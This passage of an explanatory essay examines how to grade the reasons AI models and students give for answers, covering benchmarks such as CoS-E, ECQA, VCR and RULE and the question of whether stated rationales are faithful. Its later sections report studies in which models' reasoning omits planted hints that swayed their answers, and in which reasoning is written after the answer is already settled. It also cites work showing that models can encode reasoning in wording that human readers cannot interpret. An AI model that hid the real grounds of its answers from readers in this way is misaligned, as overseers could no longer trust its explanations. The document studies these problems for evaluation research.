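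Feng and Hunter use a language model to supply missing premises. In one of their examples, a reader argues that comment sections "add a lot to the piece" and so have not failed. Feng and Hunter suggest that the missing premise could be that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work, which the reader may never have thought. A grader who fills gaps this freely can give a rationale credit for the grader's own inference.

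Valentino and colleagues' classes involve the same kind of judgement. In the bean-plant item, they reversed an implication and called it charity. In other items, an explanation that depends on a reversed implication counts as a logical error. Both decisions may be right, but they differ in how reasonable the reversed statement seems to the annotator.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators a stricter rule for questions that come with supporting documents. A rationale may leave out an inference that follows directly from its own statements, but it may not leave out a fact, even one that appears in the documents. Under this rule, the e-SNLI rationale about the stick passes because it includes the fact that holding a stick takes hands. The umbrella argument would probably fail, which suggests the rule is too strict for everyday conversation, but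 the rule reduces how much of the reasoning a grader can supply.

A theorem prover is stricter still, because it can use only the premises in its input. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 translated explanations from the same three datasets into formal logic, and the prover Isabelle then tried to derive the answers. Isabelle initially verified 36% of the explanations from e-SNLI, 12% from QASC and 2% from WorldTree. These low rates often came from syntax errors in the translation, so they don't directly measure how bad the explanations were.

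When a proof failed, GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the prover's error message. After up to ten rounds, the rates rose to 84%, 55% and 37%. The rewritten explanations are better arguments, but because GPT-4 supplied the missing links, the gains do not show that the human originals were nearly complete. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) extends the method with further checks on the translation, including its syntax, logical consistency and use of words like "all" and "some".

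### Reasons that add no information

A sentence can be true and make a valid argument but add nothing a reader could use. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in CoS-E by sorting 1,221 rationales by whether each one gave background knowledge that helps answer the question, and whether it gave away the answer. More than 88% added no background knowledge. About half of these gave away the answer, like "discount shop retail shop" for the question about cheap books. The rest of these did neither, like "This word is most relevant" for a question about why someone would like a large house.

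Only 5% of the rationales added knowledge without giving away the answer. One of these explains why a basketball with a hole would not be full of air: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." Taken literally, this is false, since an open jar is full of air. A charitable reader will take it to mean air under pressure, which makes it a good reason.

In a direct comparison on 120 questions, crowdworkers found useful background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA rationales and 30% of the CoS-E ones. They evidently judged CoS-E more generously than Sun and colleagues did, and they agreed with one another only moderately, so the gap between the datasets is more reliable than either figure.

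Sun and colleagues also ran a less direct test, in which they wrote deliberately empty rationales that merge the question and answer into a statement, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." They asked people which rationale, if either, they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge. For CoS-E, people rejected both the real and the empty rationale in 92% of cases and chose the real one in only 3%. For ECQA, people chose the real one in 73% of cases and the empty one in 9%, which Sun and colleagues think may be because people prefer simpler text.

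ECQA rationales reveal the answer more often than CoS-E rationales do. People who saw only the rationale and the options picked the right answer for 78% of the ECQA questions and 43% of the CoS-E questions. Revealing the answer is a problem for anyone who trains a model on the rationales, but it is hardly a fault in an argument, which normally has to mention its conclusion. A rationale's soundness depends on whether it also gives a reason.

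Ruling out the wrong options seems harder than supporting the right one. Aggarwal and colleagues had three judges rate samples of their own dataset, and 83% of the samples got full marks for the facts supporting the right answer, but only 67% did for the facts against the wrong ones.

### Supported steps that do not establish the answer

A longer rationale can fail even when every step is correct. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a model has to say which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly works out that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first, but it then answers *Please Give*.

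Chu and colleagues call this the local-global gap. A response is locally sound (L = 1) if the supplied text or the earlier steps support every step that matters, or in other words if every such step is grounded. It is aligned (A = 1) if the steps pursue what the question asks for, and closed (C = 1) if the steps, taken as true, establish the submitted answer. A response is globally sufficient if both of these hold:

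G = A × C

The gap occurs when L = 1 and G = 0. In the film example, L and A are 1 but C is 0.

Human annotators examined 2,598 responses by three open-weight models to questions that require combining several facts, and found this gap in 145 of them. Those 145 make up 7.0% of the responses in which every step was grounded and 46.3% of the 313 globally insufficient responses. In 69 of them, the steps established the right answer but the model submitted a different one. In 51, the model pursued the wrong target, and in the other 25 it stopped reasoning too early.

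The models had only 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the current leading models may do this less often. The finding about automatic checkers may matter more. Chu and colleagues tested three programs that compare a response's claims with the supplied text, each set to flag at most 5% of the reliable responses. The best caught 11.0% of the local-global cases but 40.8% of the responses with an ungrounded step. A judge designed to check only whether the steps establish the answer caught 56.5% of the cases in which a model submitted a different answer from the one it had established.

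Human explanations can have much the same problem. Each fact in the QASC explanation about plant reproduction is reasonable by itself, but together the facts do not show that plants require animals. An annotator who checked them one at a time would accept the explanation.

### Defects in rationales written by experts

Many of the rationales discussed so far came from crowdworkers. The audit of *Humanity's Last Exam* by Zhai and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that specialists write better ones. It lists ten kinds of defect that a rationale can have, including circular reasoning, steps that conflict with one another, rules applied where they don't hold, missing prerequisites, and reasoning that seems convincing but has a subtle fault.

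One database question required finding the lowest cost of joining two tables without storing intermediate results. The stored solution first used the query's filters to shrink the tables, which broke that restriction and led to a wrong answer. The solution depended on an unstated assumption that the question had ruled out, whereas the premise missing from the bean-plant item was harmless and any reader could fill it in.

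Among the 1,832 questions that failed the first check, about 66% of the rationales in mathematics and in biology and medicine were invalid, as were 70% in chemistry. The experts could not reach a verdict on roughly three quarters of the rationales in engineering and the humanities, or on 67% of those in physics, where another 11% were invalid. Some physics questions also had wrong answer keys.

These shares don't apply to the whole exam, because they cover only the 1,832 questions that had already raised doubts. The other 668 questions passed because the problem and the answer were correct, and a faulty rationale did not automatically disqualify them. The share of sound rationales across all 2,500 questions is therefore unknown.

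Some defects also matter more than others. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, errors of notation or terminology were the most common defect in chemistry (40%) and computer science (63%). The reasoning may still be sound despite such an error. A different category was the most common in mathematics (40%) and biology (45%). Zhai and colleagues call this category missing information in their results but conflict with established facts in their list of defects, so it is unclear which problem was more common.

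Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about these datasets. Some reference rationales are sound, but a tester has to identify those before grading against them.

### What one sentence can carry

A single sentence works well when only one link between the premise and the conclusion is missing. In the violin item, the two differ in one place, and "A violin is an instrument" connects them. The stick item similarly needs only a link between holding something and having a hand in use. A model that supplies the right link in such cases has identified what the inference depends on.

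One sentence can sometimes rule out the wrong options too, if they all fail for the same reason. For example, one ECQA question is where you would find a monkey in the wild, and the options are a zoo, a barrel, a research laboratory, captivity and Thailand. Saying that only Thailand has wild areas rules out the other four. This is harder to do for the frisbee question, because its wrong options fail for different reasons.

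A derivation with several steps does not fit in one sentence. For the train problem, a model might write, "The ratio is 3/2 because (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23." This is true and relevant, and the answer follows from the equation. But a reader has to work out why the trains are 27x and 17y metres long, why the equation describes their passing each other, and how it leads to 4x = 6y. A grader who can do this may find the sentence adequate even if the model could not have supplied the missing steps.

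## Tests in which the reason is chosen from a list

Premise 3 in the argument for grading reasons is that a model without the competence would usually fail to give a sound rationale. The simplest way to test this is to have the test-taker pick a reason from a list. Nobody has to judge writing, so it doesn't matter whether graders can tell sound rationales from fluent ones. But picking a good reason from a list may be much easier than coming up with one.

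### Two-tier tests in science education

Science educators used lists of reasons long before AI researchers did. In 1971 Pinchas Tamir proposed multiple-choice questions whose wrong options reflected common misconceptions, and had students write a justification for the option they chose. The justifications took a long time to mark, and students often wrote too little to show what they were thinking. David Treagust of Curtin University replaced the written justification with a second list, of reasons to choose from.

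In *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, Treagust explains how to build such a test. The builder lists the facts that students should know about a topic and maps how they connect, then collects students' own ideas from earlier research, interviews and written explanations. Each question has two tiers. The first offers two to four answers, and the second usually offers four reasons. The wrong reasons come from what students have said or written. Students get credit only if they pick both the right answer and the right reason.

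Treagust (2008), in *Embedded/formative/diagnostic assessment in science to engender deeper conceptual understanding*, gives an example about plants. Which gas do green plants take in in large amounts when there is no light at all, carbon dioxide or oxygen? The reasons, slightly reworded, are:

- A. Plants use this gas in photosynthesis, which goes on all the time.
- B. Plants use this gas in photosynthesis, which happens when there is no light.
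- C. Plants use this gas in respiration, which happens only when there is no light for photosynthesis.
- D. Plants use this gas in respiration, which goes on all the time.

The right pair is oxygen and D. A student who guesses gets the gas right half the time, but gets the pair right only one time in 2 × 4 = 8. Suppose a student can work out 40% of such questions, reasons included, and guesses on the rest. If only the answer counts, the expected score is 40 + 60/2 = 70%. If the pair counts, it is 40 + 60/8 = 47.5%. Counting the pair therefore raises the share of questions marked correct that the student worked out from 57% to 84%.

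The reasons revealed specific misconceptions as well as guessing. Among 68 Year 11 students, 64.7% chose oxygen, but only 27.9% chose it for the right reason. A larger group, 33.8%, chose oxygen with reason C. These students had a false rule that gives the right answer for a plant in the dark, and they would probably have answered a question about respiration in daylight incorrectly. Among 137 Year 8 students, 38.7% chose the right gas and 8.8% the right pair. Both figures are lower than guessing would produce, so these students probably had definite but mistaken ideas.

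Another of Treagust's questions shows how the list of reasons can add nothing. It asks whether respiration in plants takes place in every cell, only in root cells or only in leaf cells. The right reason is that all living cells need energy, and the wrong ones are about what only leaves or only roots have or need. In Year 9, 38.6% of students chose "every plant cell", and all of them also chose the right reason. They may well have understood it, but someone who guessed "every plant cell" could also have found the right reason, because it is the only one about all cells. With three answers and four reasons, the chance of getting both right by random guessing is 1 in 12, but it rises to 1 in 3 for someone who guesses the answer and then picks the reason that matches its wording.

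### Students who fitted the reason to the answer

*Comparing two types of diagnostic items to evaluate understanding* (Chu, Chandrasegaran and Treagust, 2018) describes a related objection that Griffard and Wandersee raised in 2001. They watched six pre-medical students work through four two-tier questions on photosynthesis. The students treated the second tier as a separate question and picked whichever option followed logically from their first choice, and none looked for the reason behind their own answer. Griffard and Wandersee concluded that the questions measured test-taking skill more than knowledge of photosynthesis.

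Chu, Chandrasegaran and Treagust reply that the questions were meant for secondary schools, where students know less. That is a fair point about difficulty, and six students is a very small sample, but neither shows that younger students choose their reasons differently. The objection matters most to a teacher who wants to know which belief led a student to an answer. The argument for grading reasons does not depend on knowing that belief, and working out which statement supports a given answer is itself an inference. A correct choice is not useful evidence of that inference when it can be made from the wording alone, as in the question about plant cells.

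A list can also supply ideas that a student would not have had. Chu, Chandrasegaran and Treagust gave 18 questions about heat to two groups of 13- and 14-year-olds at a school in Singapore. The groups had similar results on earlier exams. One group of 173 wrote their reasons, and another of 143 chose them from a list. On the five questions about boiling, at most 2% of those who wrote their reasons gave both a right answer and an acceptable reason, compared with 10–25% of those who chose from the list. The researchers suggest that the listed reasons acted as scaffolding. On one of these questions, 52% of the students with the list chose the right answer, against 24% of those without it, although both groups had the same answer options. The listed reasons may also have given hints about the answer, though this did not happen on every question.

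Choosing a reason was not always easier than writing one. On a question about the temperatures of the ice and the wooden stick in a popsicle that had spent a day in the freezer, 11% of the students who wrote a reason succeeded, compared with 5% of those who chose one. The markers seem to have accepted incomplete written explanations, such as that the two parts "are cooled evenly", whereas students choosing from the list had to recognise the full explanation.

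The main practical advantage of lists was that they were easier to mark than written explanations, but language models have reduced that advantage. In *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025), a model graded students on whether they had both the right answer and a correct written explanation. Its overall results differed from a human grader's by no more than 3%, and it identified students who had the right answer but explained it wrongly.

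Lists of options also help language models. *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) reports that small models often work out an answer and then select the option closest to it, so they can make an error along the way and still choose the right option. The best of them, Qwen 3 1.7B, chose the right answer 84.68% of the time, but its written reasoning was fully correct only 38.25% of the time.

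### Whether reasons are harder than answers

If choosing the right reason takes more understanding than choosing the right answer, the second tier should be harder. Researchers checked this in 2015 with a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing tests. It gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct response at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

so a student whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

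Reasons were harder than answers on a test about light taken by 2,382 secondary students in Korea and Singapore. The average difficulty was −0.02 for reasons and −0.61 for answers, so a student of average ability (θ = 0) had about a 50% chance of getting a typical reason right and a 65% chance of getting a typical answer right. But a test of scientific reasoning taken by 582 American undergraduates showed no consistent pattern. In its questions on proportions, the answers were harder (0.57) than the reasons (−0.40), with success rates of about 36% and 60% for a student of average ability.

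These comparisons are less certain than they look. The researchers set the students' average ability to zero separately for answers and for reasons, so when the reasons appear harder, the students could equally have been weaker at choosing them. The basic Rasch model also has no term for guessing, which can make questions with few options seem easier than they are.

On the light test, students' estimated ability to choose answers about visibility correlated at 0.92 with their estimated ability to choose reasons about it. Their estimated abilities to choose answers about visibility and about how light travels correlated at only 0.55. The reasons therefore ranked students in much the same order as the answers did. Asking for a reason still helps to identify lucky guesses and particular misconceptions, but on this test it did not measure a largely separate ability.

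### Visual Commonsense Reasoning

In 2018, AI researchers built a much larger test of this kind, Visual Commonsense Reasoning, which they presented in *From Recognition to Cognition*. Its questions are about film scenes, and for each one a model first chooses one of four answers and then one of four reasons. One picture shows a man pointing a gun, and the question is why. The right answer is that he and another man are robbing a bank, and the right reason is that there is something like a bank vault in the background. All four reasons mention robbers or banks, so a test-taker has to look at the picture to choose between, for example, a vault and barred windows.

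The builders needed wrong options for all these questions without paying people to write them, so they reused right answers and reasons from other questions. Each one appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one. A model therefore gains nothing by learning which sentences tend to be right. To decide which sentence r_j to borrow for question q_i, whose own right response is r_i, they used the score

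log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

P_rel measures how relevant the borrowed sentence is to the question, and P_sim measures how similar its meaning is to that of the right response. A good wrong option is relevant but not so similar that it would also be correct. The number λ sets the balance between relevance and similarity, and the builders chose a value at which people still scored above 90%.

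This worked against one kind of shortcut, choosing from the options alone. When the language model BERT saw only the four options, it chose 27.7% of the answers and 26.2% of the reasons correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. But BERT did much better when it also saw the question, still without the picture. It then chose 53.9% of the answers correctly, and 64.5% of the reasons when it was also shown the correct answer. It got both right for 35.0% of the questions, compared with 6.2% expected from guessing.

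R2C, the model introduced with the test, did use the pictures. Removing its visual input lowered its score by 10.7 points for answers (from 63.8% to 53.1%) but by only 4.0 for reasons (from 67.2% to 63.2%). Camburu and colleagues found the reverse when they hid the first sentence of each pair, which hurt written reasons much more than labels. One cause is that the test reveals the correct answer before the model chooses a reason, and an answer such as "they are robbing a bank" already gives a good deal of information about the picture.

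### Why the joint score equals the product

The share of questions on which BERT gets both parts right, 0.350, is almost exactly the product of its two separate scores (0.539 × 0.645 = 0.348). The same holds for other systems, including UNITER, a later model whose results appear alongside the older ones in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022).

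| | Answer (%) | Reason, given the right answer (%) | Both (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| UNITER | 75.5 | 77.3 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 |

Two events are independent when the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. Given BERT's separate scores, the share of questions on which it got both the answer and the reason right could have been anywhere from 18.4% to 53.9%, so its closeness to the product is informative. BERT chose the right reason for 64.9% of the questions it had answered correctly and 64.0% of those it had answered wrongly. Knowing that BERT had answered a question correctly therefore barely helped predict whether it would pick the right reason. If both choices had depended on understanding the scene, one would expect BERT to do better on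 the reasons for questions it had answered correctly.

Choosing the right answer and choosing the right reason are nearly independent from question to question, but this does not show that the two abilities are unrelated. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each task, so the second copy could not use anything the first had learned. The second copy also received the correct answer whatever the first had chosen, so misunderstanding the scene was less likely to spoil both choices. The human scores have the same pattern, partly because different groups of five people chose the answers and the reasons. Systems that are better at answers are also generally better at reasons.

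Ayyubi, Tanjim and Kriegman (2019), in *Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, objected that this design turns the test into two independent question-answering tasks. They trained one model for both tasks and passed its answer to the second as a blend of the four options, weighted by its confidence in each. The model got 65.7% of the answers right, 61.1% of the reasons, and both together 41.1% of the time. If the two were independent, it would have got both right 40.1% of the time, so the link between them was still weak. These figures imply that it chose the correct reason 63% of the time when its answer was right and 58% of the time when its answer was wrong. In the second case, it was choosing a justification for an answer it had not given. The blend may have included some of the correct answer, but a model that chose reasons to support its own answer should have shown a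 larger gap.

### The word-overlap shortcut

If models were not relying much on the picture, they may have been relying on words that the answer and the reason share. The crowdworker who wrote an answer also wrote its reason, usually about the same people doing the same thing. In one item the answer is "He's about to start singing", and the right reason starts "Everyone else is singing". A reason taken from another film is less likely to mention singing, so a model can find the right one by matching words.

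Li and colleagues tested this by removing the question and leaving only the right answer. R2C's score for reasons fell from 67.2% to 66.3%, and two other models lost less. The small drop alone doesn't prove that the models were matching words, because one can often guess the question from the answer. But the researchers also found a case where R2C answered correctly and then chose a wrong reason that shared more words, such as "attractive", with the question and answer.

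They then replaced some words with synonyms, and R2C's score for reasons fell to 54.7%. Bad English may explain some of the fall, since their paraphrasing tool turned "about to start singing" into "around to begin singing". Further training on the reworded text raised the score to 59.9%. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, made smaller changes to a few words in the answer options and also found that performance dropped significantly. According to *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024), models rely on such links between texts especially when they choose reasons.

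A list can also be unfair to a model. Li and colleagues describe a case in which their own model chose a reason that explained the right answer but was not the stored one. The scoring counted this as an error, and a fixed list offers no way to credit a second good reason.

### Reasons for rejecting the other options

A better list would contain only reasons that belong to the same question. In *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2023) built a dataset of this kind, called RULE, from multiple-choice questions written for graduate admission exams. In one passage, Trisha says that families no longer provide stability and should return to traditional values. Jerod replies that families may be less stable but are good enough. The main question is what they disagree about. The right option is whether the family is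 "adequate as it is", and one wrong option is whether it is "no longer traditional".

For each of 1,200 questions, crowdworkers wrote one sentence per option explaining why it was right or wrong. For example, the reason for rejecting the option "no longer traditional" is that Trisha and Jerod both agree that families have changed in this way. Another worker then tried to match each reason to its option, and the researchers discarded the reasons that were not matched correctly, about a fifth of the total. A language model turned each option into a subquestion asking why it was right or wrong, with the reasons for all the options as the choices. Three people then tried each subquestion to check that it was answerable. This left 3,003 subquestions for 943 main questions.

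The design removes the advantage of picking whichever sentence sounds best, because a reason that is right for one subquestion is wrong for the others. LLaMA 2 70B answered 80.3% of the main questions correctly but only 60.0% of the subquestions. It scored 90.0% on reasons for accepting the right option, against 93.0% for people, but only 49.4% on reasons for rejecting the wrong ones, against 78.9% for people. For the main questions it had answered correctly, it scored 59.9% on the subquestions, almost the same as on the full set. It got every subquestion right for only 21.8% of those main questions.

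People also scored about the same on the subquestions when they had answered the main question correctly (82.9%) as they did overall (82.6%). So the lack of a link between answer and reason is not unique to models, and some of the subquestions may be confusing. One asks what evidence suggests that a disagreement over whether the family is no longer traditional "is not valid". Kawabata and Sugawara also estimate that about 10% of their reasons are unsatisfactory.

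To see whether awkward negative wording explained the poor results, the researchers dropped the subquestions and asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to match each option to its reason. It chose the right reason for 89.7% of the correct options and 31.5% of the incorrect ones. They concluded that the model had a serious problem understanding why options are wrong. It may instead have kept choosing the reason that best supported the main answer, which would produce the same pattern. In either case, it could often choose the right option without being able to identify what was wrong with the others.

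One result from RULE supports premise 3 quite directly. Before training on the exam questions, the model UnifiedQA-v2 3B answered 45.5% of the main questions and 47.9% of the subquestions correctly. Training raised its score on the main questions to 66.8% but lowered its score on the subquestions to 25.3%, about what guessing would give. Kawabata and Sugawara suspect that the model had learned superficial features of the answer options. If so, the shortcut helped the model choose answers but not reasons, as premise 3 predicts. The training may also have made the model worse at any unfamiliar kind of question.

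However, when the researchers hid the passage from InstructGPT, its score on the main questions fell by 23 points, to 41.0%, while its score on the subquestions fell by only about 4, to 58.8%. It still chose the correct reason for 86.4% of the right options. A model that has not read what Trisha and Jerod said cannot infer what they disagree about, so most of that 86.4% must have come from links between the subquestion and the listed reasons.

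The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably score much higher on both datasets. Higher scores would not prove that they had made the inference, because stronger models may also be better at connecting a reason with an answer. A tester can check by running the same model with and without the picture or passage and counting only the improvement with it. For InstructGPT on RULE, that improvement was about 4 points.

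## Whether the stated reason is the one the model used

A model can pick or write a good reason for an answer it got in some other way. Premise 4 in the argument for grading reasons rules this out by assuming that stated reasons are faithful, meaning they describe what actually produced the answer. Judging how convincing a rationale is can't show whether it is faithful, because a rationale can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse.

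Take the item about the adult with the stick. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" either because it connected the stick with a hand in use, or because it had mostly met the word "empty-handed" in contradictions. All four combinations are then possible:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The model used the stick and writes, "Holding a stick takes a hand, so the adult is not empty-handed." | The model used the word "empty-handed" and writes the same sentence about the stick. |
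| Implausible | The model used the word and writes, "Sentences with 'empty-handed' in them are usually contradictions." | The model used the word and writes, "Adults dressed in black do not walk." |

The two plausible rationales are identical, so reading them more closely will not reveal which is faithful. A tester needs other evidence, such as how the model answers when the question changes slightly.

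### Having a reason and using it

Philosophers distinguish between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. Imagine a juror who has heard strong fingerprint evidence but thinks the defendant is guilty because of his tattoos. The juror has propositional justification, meaning a good reason for the belief, but lacks doxastic justification because the belief isn't based on that reason. The juror would have reached the same verdict if the fingerprints had pointed to someone else.

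Now imagine a student who guesses that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and writes a proof only when the teacher asks for one. An odd number is twice some whole number plus one, so the sum is

(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1)

which is even. The proof is sound, but it would be unfaithful as an account of the guess. It may still become the student's reason for the belief from then on. If a classmate seemed to find a mistake in the proof, the student might start to doubt the result, whereas the juror would not care about a mistake in the fingerprint report. So a reason that played no part in producing an answer can support it later, and a test of faithfulness has to specify which of these it is about. Premise 4 is about what produced the answer.

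### Changing the question

The juror would have believed the same thing if the evidence had changed, and one way to test a model is to change the evidence it is given. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editing program to change a model's answer by inserting a few words into the question. They then checked whether the new rationale mentioned any of the inserted words.

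In one item, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the editor changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable, since the man's suit is black. But its new reason was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour, even though the colour had changed the answer.

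Using this editor and random insertions, the researchers found at least one such failure for 31–37% of the e-SNLI items and 49–59% of the CoS-E items, depending on how they had trained the model. These are not rates of unfaithfulness, because the researchers tried many insertions per item and counted an item if even one produced a failure. The models were also small and predated the current generation. An inserted word might also make a model attend to another part of the question, which the rationale then correctly reflects. Atanasova and colleagues accept that this can happen but expect it to be rare.

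Another test worked in the other direction, turning the rationale into a new question. One original item described people talking outside a building and asked whether they were having a chat before going into the work building. The model answered "neutral", giving the reason that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment". The stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer, which probably depended on a detail the reason left out, the work building. On a dataset where the model picks the sentence that defies common sense, this test found up to 40% of the rationales unfaithful.

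### Planting a hint

If a tester plants a cue that changes a model's answer, a faithful rationale should mention that cue. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these swayed models on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention the cues.

Young repeated the exercise on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure was as follows:

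1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Young keeps the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. A judge, in the main analysis Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the written reasoning openly depends on the hint.

Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

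Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had reported much lower rates in 2025, of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests the difference comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even the low rates may be an improvement on older models, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

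The definition of acknowledgement matters a great deal. Young also tried a second procedure, which accepts any reasoning that contains telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and passes only the remaining cases to three model judges. The two procedures gave these rates:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Phrases, then three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
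| An expert favours this option | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

An expert's opinion is the hint that models acknowledge most often by one measure and second least often by the other. Much of this difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the expert and then argues for the same option on other grounds. Whether that reasoning is faithful depends on how much the other grounds contributed to the answer, which can't be determined from the text.

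All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options. People who grade reasons are often more worried about right answers reached through a shortcut, which resembles a helpful hint. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, Young's figures overstate how faithful stated reasons are when the answer is right.

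When a hint changes an answer and the rationale doesn't mention the hint, the rationale is at least incomplete. When the rationale does mention it, we learn only that the model disclosed that one influence. The test also cannot detect influences that nobody planted, though these exist too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning in models that rationalised contradictory answers without any planted hint.

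### Altering or removing the rationale

Testers can also keep the question the same and change the model's reasoning. In the train problem, they might change the line 4x = 6y to 4x = 8y and let the model continue. If it then gives the ratio as 2, it is calculating from the text. If it still gives 3/2, it has either ignored the changed line or corrected it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this on Claude models, in which they cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. According to Young, they found that the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

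Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at successive points and made the model answer immediately. At the same points, they used a probe, a small program trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal activations. They also used another model to check whether the reasoning written so far had settled on an answer.

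On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer long before a reader could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

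On a recall question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that fits an older version of the language, and its prediction changed when the written reasoning turned to the differences between versions.

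A model may make an inference at once and then write out that same inference, much as a person might see that the third side of the triangle is 13 and then cite Pythagoras, so an early answer does not make the later reasoning false. The experiment does show that the model could often give those answers without most of the written steps. If removing the text changes the answer, the text matters, but perhaps not because of what it says. Young cites a demonstration by Roger and Greenblatt that models can encode reasoning in their wording in ways human readers cannot interpret.

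### Comparing what drives the answer and the rationale

If the stated reason produced the answer, the same parts of the question should influence both. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested this in two ways in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They added noise to the input to see whether answers and rationales got worse at similar noise levels, and they calculated which input words most influenced each. The model they tested, a version of T5, did well on both tests. They describe this association as necessary for faithfulness, but it is not sufficient, because the word "empty-handed" might influence both a model's label and its sentence about sticks and hands even if the model did not use the reason in that sentence to choose the label.

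Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared influences inside the model. They first run the model on a question, then run it again with a few words replaced so that a different answer is right. Next, they repeat the second run but restore one internal state from the first. The more this brings back the original answer, the more that state contributed to it. Repeating this for every layer and relevant word position gives a table of contributions to the answer, C_a. The same procedure gives a table for the explanation, C_e, and the faithfulness score is

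CaF = 1 − CD(C_e, C_a)

where CD is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two tables have the same pattern.

On CoS-E questions, the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 39 and 37 out of 100. A test based on random word insertions also gave them similar scores, 57 and 59. But CC-SHAP, an earlier measure that compares only the influence of input words, gave them 89 and 15. Yeo and colleagues argue that CC-SHAP is unreliable because it runs the model on unnatural combinations of words. Each comparison used only 100 questions per task, but the sample alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 74 points. Whether one model appears to explain itself more faithfully than another may depend on the measure used.

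According to Yeo and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank, who devised CC-SHAP, object more generally that most so-called tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs stay consistent when the tester changes something. A model could be perfectly consistent and still give a wrong account of how it gets its answers.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Having a model write the reason first lets the answer depend on it, but may not make the rationale more faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a rationale has to support some answer, so a model that writes one first must already have settled on an answer, at least implicitly.

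In one tested arrangement, one model writes a rationale from the question, and a second model picks an answer from only the rationale and the options. The second model never sees the question, so its choice has to depend on the rationale. On one version of CoS-E, it chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 62% when it was given rationales from a single model that produced the answer and the reason together, and 85% when it was given human ones. Making the answer depend on the rationale therefore lowered the quality of the rationales.

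Young describes a stricter method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates the question into a computer program and the program calculates the answer, so we can be sure that the written steps produced the answer. But the method only suits questions that a program can express, and it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program.

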